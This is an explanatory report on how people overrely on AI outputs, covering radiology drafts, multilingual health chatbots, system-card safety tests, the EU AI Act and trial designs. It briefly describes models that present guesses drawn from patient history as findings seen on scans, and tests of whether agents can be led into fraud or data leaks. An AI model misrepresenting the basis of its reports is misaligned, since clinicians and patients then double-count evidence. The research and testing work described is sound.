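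Experts' approval of AI reports is also a poor substitute for evidence of how radiologists use them in practice. In a large chest X-ray study, readers found 70.5% of AI reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports. But the readers' task was to judge the reports, and a radiologist with a queue of scans to finish may look less carefully at a draft.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists checked reports, and one of them made about 80% of the corrections to the AI-generated ones. Planting errors helps because researchers then know in advance what a careful reader should find.

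*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* reports how radiologists' conclusions changed after they saw advice from DeepSeek-R1, which worked from written findings rather than the scans. Of 500 conclusions, 104 changed from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, raising overall accuracy from 77% to 93%.

The 24 harmful changes were about 6% of the conclusions that had been right at first. This isn't the overreliance rate, which depends on how often DeepSeek-R1 was wrong. For example, if the model was wrong in 40 of the 500 cases and its errors caused all 24 changes, radiologists would have given up a right answer in more than half of the cases where the model was wrong.

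### Reports that follow the history instead of the scan

Some errors are hard to notice because they fit everything else the reader knows about the patient. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in ten models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the models in November 2025 on five difficult cases of back pain.

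For three patients, the models received CT or MRI images with almost no other information. They often missed the main abnormality and averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. For the other two patients, they also received the patient's history and test results, which were deliberately mismatched with the images. They averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

One of these two patients had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The record included a positive test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker associated with the disease. Most models named the disease correctly, but they tended to miss or misdiagnose secondary problems visible only in the images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models diagnosed from the text and described the scan to match. Even in a case without a history, DeepSeek seems to have invented plausible findings from the words "low back pain" in the question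 and the labels left on the images.

That explanation is plausible, but two cases with a history can't show how common the problem is. The cases with and without a history also involved different patients and different scales, so their averages aren't comparable. A better test would keep the scan the same and change the history. If a model reported inflamed joints when the history mentioned HLA-B27 but not when it mentioned lifting a heavy box, its description would clearly be based on the text. Newer models probably read scans better, but researchers could give them the same test.

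Using the history isn't a mistake in itself, and radiologists do it too. The harm comes when a report presents a guess from the history as something visible on the scan, because the doctor then counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the history makes a disease 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1, and a genuine finding on the scan would make the odds five times higher:

3 to 1 × 5 = 15 to 1, or about 94%

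If the model took the "finding" from the history, the scan has added nothing and the probability is still 75%. The doctor may cancel a further test because the scan seems to have confirmed the diagnosis.

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that fluent writing can mask omitted nodules and findings on the wrong side of the body. A sentence about inflamed joints reads just as well whether or not the model found them in the image, and it also sounds likely if the patient has HLA-B27. A radiologist can check the image, but a family doctor or patient often has only the report.

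The models were less reliable on the imaging cases, but they included a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, in only 28% of those answers, compared with 83% of answers to written questions about back pain. A generic disclaimer might not have helped much, since it doesn't identify which finding to doubt.

Drafting tools could have the same problem. The model in the Chicago study received the reason for the examination, so a request mentioning suspected pneumonia might make the draft more likely to mention pneumonia. The tool tested by Pellegrini and colleagues also used whatever the radiologist had already typed. They found that its suggestions clearly depended on the X-ray, but that learned language patterns could influence them too. If a radiologist began a sentence with a mistake, the tool might complete the sentence without correcting the mistake.

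Showing a separate assessment based only on the scan might expose some of these errors, although seeing such disagreements barely changed people's decisions about used cars. Researchers could also plant errors in drafted reports, some that fit the patient's history and some that conflict with it. If radiologists caught far fewer of the errors that fit, studies that plant errors at random would underestimate how often radiologists miss a model's most believable mistakes.

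## What the gaps mean for claims that a system is safe to deploy

A hospital or company may argue that a system is safe because the model is accurate and a person checks its output. This argument may hold for written English but not for another language, or for images or speech. In a hypothetical example, a health service uses a chatbot to draft answers to patients' questions about medicines, and nurses check each draft before sending it. Tests in English went well, and the service now wants to offer answers in Hausa.

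The argument carries over only if the chatbot makes about as few errors in Hausa, the nurses catch about as large a share of them, and the errors they miss do about as little harm. These quantities multiply:

expected harm = number of answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × harm per uncaught error

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that nurses catch, or one minus their overreliance rate. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time in English and nurses catch 60% of its errors. In Hausa, it might be wrong as much as 15% of the time, and nurses might catch as few as 30%. The table shows how many wrong answers would reach patients for every 1,000 answers the chatbot gives.

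| | Nurses catch 60% of errors | Nurses catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong 5% of the time | 20 | 35 |
| Chatbot wrong 15% of the time | 60 | 105 |

Over these ranges, the error rate matters more. Tripling it triples the number of uncaught errors, while halving the detection rate raises that number by 75%. If the health service could measure only one of the two in Hausa, it should measure the error rate. But if it found an error rate of 15%, it still wouldn't know whether 60 or 105 wrong answers would reach patients.

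The more a safety claim depends on human checking, the more the detection rate matters. If a chatbot were wrong 5% of the time in both English and Hausa, and nurses caught 95% of its errors in English but 60% in Hausa, they would miss 2.5 errors per 1,000 answers in English and 20 in Hausa, eight times as many.

Studying each change separately would also understate the danger. A lower detection rate alone adds 15 uncaught errors and a higher error rate alone adds 40, but together they add 85. Both changes may well occur in the same language, because a language with little digital text for training a model also has fewer leaflets and websites a nurse could use to check an answer.

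The harm done by each error could outweigh both. If patients who speak Hausa are less likely to have a pharmacist who would notice a wrong dose, each uncaught error will do more harm. The formula also leaves out the right answers that nurses reject. If the chatbot was wrong 5% of the time and nurses rejected 20% of its right answers, 190 of every 1,000 patients would wait longer even though the chatbot had answered correctly.

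### What developers report

When developers release a model, they publish safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, covers unusually many languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages including Yoruba and Igbo, and 93.0% on a test covering English and ten Indian languages.

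These scores are impressive, but an average doesn't give the health service the error rate it needs. If the model were wrong 5% of the time in 38 languages and 15% of the time in the other four, its average accuracy would be about 94%. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, which cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of requests when testers gave it no further instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate with those instructions must have been at least 96.7% in every language. Without them, it could have been as low as 63% in one language if the model responded perfectly in the other six. A company that builds a product on the model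 without adding safety instructions would therefore learn much less from the pooled figure about how the model responds in Korean or Hindi.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which testers combine text and pictures to request something the model should refuse. These tests measure whether the response is safe, so a model could refuse every such request and still misread the dose on Omar's medicine bottle.

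OpenAI also reports results on "production benchmarks", which are based on difficult real conversations and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, cover multiple languages. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The error rates are therefore useful for comparing models but shouldn't be used in the formula above.

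Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives one figure for safety across several languages, a change of 0.11 percentage points from the previous model, and one for safety with images, a change of 0.33 points. A reader can tell from these figures that little changed, but not how safe the model is in a particular language, such as Hausa.

All these tests score the model's responses, and none involves a person deciding whether to act on them. Anthropic's card covers subjects from cybersecurity to the model's welfare, but its table of contents lists no test of whether users catch mistakes. In the card's longer conversations about harmful requests, another Claude model plays the user.

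Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions without looking anything up, it declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score was about the same, but users now have to catch mistakes on some questions that Mythos 5 would have declined to answer.

### What "multilingual coverage" can mean

Developers and researchers often cite the number of languages a test covers as evidence of safety. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked what such numbers meant for Hausa, Swahili and French. They audited each language's portion of a dataset separately, for a total of 25 portions from 20 datasets.

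Readers often could not tell from the headline number that the evidence about a particular language was weak. Some material described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated English. Datasets were less likely to report annotator agreement for the language with the least data, and several reused the same text. Onuoha and colleagues found nothing originally written in Hausa or Swahili for testing how models handle self-harm or sexual content.

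Researchers in one project put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation process. The Swahili material easily passed their own quality threshold, but the Hausa material fell below it. Onuoha and colleagues take this as evidence that such gaps can be measured and fixed. The result does show that the gaps can be measured, but the success with Swahili doesn't show that the Hausa material would be easy to fix.

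The audit is also weaker evidence about low-resource languages in general. It covers only one language at each resource level, so a difference between Hausa and French could come from something other than the amount of data. Researchers also disagree about which level Swahili belongs to.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey by Röttger and colleagues that found 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were entirely in English. These datasets mostly concern what models will produce, so the figure doesn't measure the shortage of studies on reliance. For example, the health service couldn't use another dataset of harmful requests in Hausa to learn how its nurses rely on a model.

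Governments have begun testing in other languages too. Onuoha and colleagues describe the third joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, to which Kenya contributed a Swahili part. Native speakers reviewed the material and wrote some of it. The institutes tested whether AI agents, which can use tools and take actions, could be led into committing fraud or leaking private information. These tests matter for an agent with access to someone's bank account, but Onuoha and colleagues point out that they did not evaluate safety in Swahili as a whole.

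### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people need to be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that these include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. For systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry group. Many medical tools will therefore have the later date, and a general chatbot that answers Ana's question about a cold remedy may not count as high-risk.

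Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch or prescribe an experiment to measure that share. A provider could plausibly argue that a warning in the instructions meets the duty on automation bias, but the plain disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested helped with only one of their two tasks.

Without changing the law, a regulator could ask for more informative evidence, such as the detection rate among typical users in each language the provider advertises. A provider with only English results would then have to explain why it expects the same rate in Hausa.

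### How far English evidence carries over

There is a good case for using English evidence as a guide, because newer models make far fewer errors in other languages as well as in English. GPT-4o was wrong on 19% of the English exam questions used by Rathi and colleagues, while Fable 5.1's error rate averaged 6% on similar questions across 42 languages. If people caught 60% of GPT-4o's errors, 76 errors per 1,000 English answers would remain. Fable 5.1 would leave 60 even if people caught none. The question sets and test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for a complete failure of human checking.

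People's reliance also seems similar across languages in some respects. The French speakers in the bilingual experiment responded to hedges and strengtheners much as they did in English. Explanations had similar effects in Kim's English experiment and the German one about used cars. A designer who learns from an English study that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing should probably expect the same in German.

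Safety training also carries over considerably between languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues took two sizes of Llama 3.1 that others had modified to stop refusing harmful requests, and trained them to refuse again. Training the larger model only on English examples cut its rate of harmful responses in six less-resourced European languages, including Polish and Latvian, from 69% to 9%.

They nevertheless conclude that English training is not enough, because training on all 12 languages in their study reduced that rate to 0.8%. In Slovenian, the larger model gave harmful responses 20% of the time after English training and 1.5% after training in all 12. But the multilingual set had 12 times as many examples, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. With the smaller model, English training did slightly better in the less-resourced languages, at 3.3% compared with 6.0%.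 Their results are clearer evidence for testing in Slovenian than for any particular way of training.

The case for separate tests is much stronger when the problem is local. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that safety tests translated from English often miss harms specific to a culture. It describes a study in which a small open model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English test probably wouldn't mention those products, and a nurse who had never heard of them might not catch the error.

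Better average accuracy can still leave gaps like the one Du and colleagues found between English and Tamil. People may also check less as a model improves, like the VisionPal user who gradually stopped confirming its answers. If accuracy rose from 95% to 98% while the share of errors people caught fell from 60% to zero, uncaught errors would stay at 20 per 1,000 answers.

Evidence from studies in English seems least useful when a new language or modality takes away the user's means of checking. Someone fluent in French can look for contradictions in a French answer, much as an English reader can in English. But someone who sends a translation they can't read has to rely on back-translation or another aid, and Omar can't look at the label. Experiments with fluent English readers can't measure how often either of them would catch an error, however many are run.

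It therefore makes sense to require less new evidence for a French version of a text chatbot than for a Hausa one, and to require the most when users can't read or see what the model is describing. The French version still needs an accuracy test, but a small check may be enough to show that people catch errors about as often as they do in English. This approach could miss unexpected differences, such as the Japanese speakers' greater reliance on hedges, so developers shouldn't skip even the small check.

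### What waiting costs

Requiring a separate test in every language would also do harm if it delayed a system that would have helped people. English speakers would get the system first, and speakers of small languages would wait longest because researchers find it hardest to recruit participants and raters who speak those languages. Many speakers of small languages may also have the fewest alternatives.

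Whether to delay a launch for testing depends on what people would do without the system and on whether the test could change the decision. Suppose that 120 in every 1,000 Hausa-speaking patients now act on wrong information. Even with the worst combination in the table, the system would reduce that to 105, assuming that nurses replace every wrong answer they catch with a right one. If the health service handles 1,000 questions a month, delaying the launch for a six-month test would lead to between 90 and 600 more wrong decisions, even though the service should launch whatever the result. It could instead measure the detection rate after launch to learn how to improve that rate.

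If only 50 in every 1,000 patients act on wrong information now, launching the system could prevent 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 or cause 55 more. Testing it first would then be well worth some delay. The severity of the mistakes could change either calculation, because a few fatal dosing mistakes may outweigh many small improvements.

Holding back an official service doesn't stop people from using other chatbots. Many Chinese patients already consult one before they see a doctor. If Hausa speakers would otherwise ask a general chatbot the same questions with no nurse involved, the official service should be compared with that chatbot, and the case for launching it becomes stronger.

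A basic test might also take only a few weeks, which is a modest delay for a service that could run for years. About 100 wrong answers would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within roughly 10 percentage points. Twenty nurses could each review 100 answers, five of them wrong, though the margin would be wider if some nurses were much better at catching errors than others. An error rate this low would also be unlikely to make the nurses unusually suspicious.

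### What a sufficient study would contain

A short test can't show what happens after months of use. Nurses may learn which answers to doubt, or they may stop reading carefully. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change.

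They define four estimands, the exact quantities that a study aims to estimate. Suppose researchers measure how often nurses give patients a correct answer, and compare nurses with different histories on the same day:

| Nurses' history with the chatbot | Correct answers today |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it for three months, including today | 74% |
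| Had it for three months, but not today | 66% |

- immediate effect = 80% − 70% = 10 points
- habituation effect = 74% − 80% = −6 points
- global effect = 74% − 70% = 4 points
- skilling effect = 66% − 70% = −4 points

The global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, matters most for a decision to deploy. In this example, a one-day experiment would show a gain of 10 points, but the gain after three months is 4. The negative skilling effect means that nurses have become worse at answering without the chatbot, which would matter if it went offline.

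Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups: one has the system throughout, one never has it, one starts at staggered times, and one has it from the beginning but loses it at staggered times. With five periods, this gives ten schedules. The health service could begin helping some patients on the first day, which reduces the drawback of waiting.

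In many trials, including the Madrid experiment, researchers instead decide at random, for each case, whether to show the advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate of the global effect when people's behaviour changes with exposure. For example, suppose nurses follow 60% of a chatbot's suggestions at first and would follow 80% after long daily use. If a trial shows suggestions for only half the questions, then under Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias, nurses would settle at about 70%, and the trial would miss half of the increase.

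The double wedge needs many more people because it spreads them across so many schedules. The Madrid experiment had 13 doctors, barely more than one for each of the ten schedules. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that when there are few participants, researchers may do better to give half of them the system throughout and the other half no system. This design would let them estimate the global effect but not separate its causes.

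Even the full design doesn't measure reliance by itself. A habituation effect of −6 points could mean that nurses have begun to accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, or that they have become tired of it and ignore its right ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. It would be more direct to count accepted wrong answers, which overreliance increases, separately from rejected right answers, which alert fatigue increases.

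Researchers would need to know which answers were wrong, and at a 5% error rate, natural mistakes would accumulate slowly. They could plant errors in the chatbot's answers to practice questions, which would be mixed into the nurses' work but involve no real patients. The planted errors should be ones the chatbot has made in Hausa, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Fluent Hausa speakers with medical training would have to judge the answers and rate how much harm each error could do.

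The participants should be the people who would use the system, working at their normal speed with their usual sources. For a label-reading app, they would be blind people asking about photographs they took themselves. For a voice assistant, they would be people listening to answers, able to interrupt and ask for a repeat. Some participants should also work in English with matched errors. If participants caught few of the errors in both languages, the health service would need to improve checking everywhere. If they caught few only in Hausa, that would point to a problem with the language or with what nurses can check.

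Wang and Baiocchi's formal results assume that each decision gets one recommendation and that the system doesn't change during the trial, so they don't strictly cover many language models. A health service could come close to meeting these assumptions by treating each draft answer as one recommendation and keeping the same version of the model until the trial ends. After an update, it could measure the new error rate fairly quickly by running the model on old questions. It would need to repeat the test with nurses if the new model made different kinds of mistakes or its answers sounded more certain.
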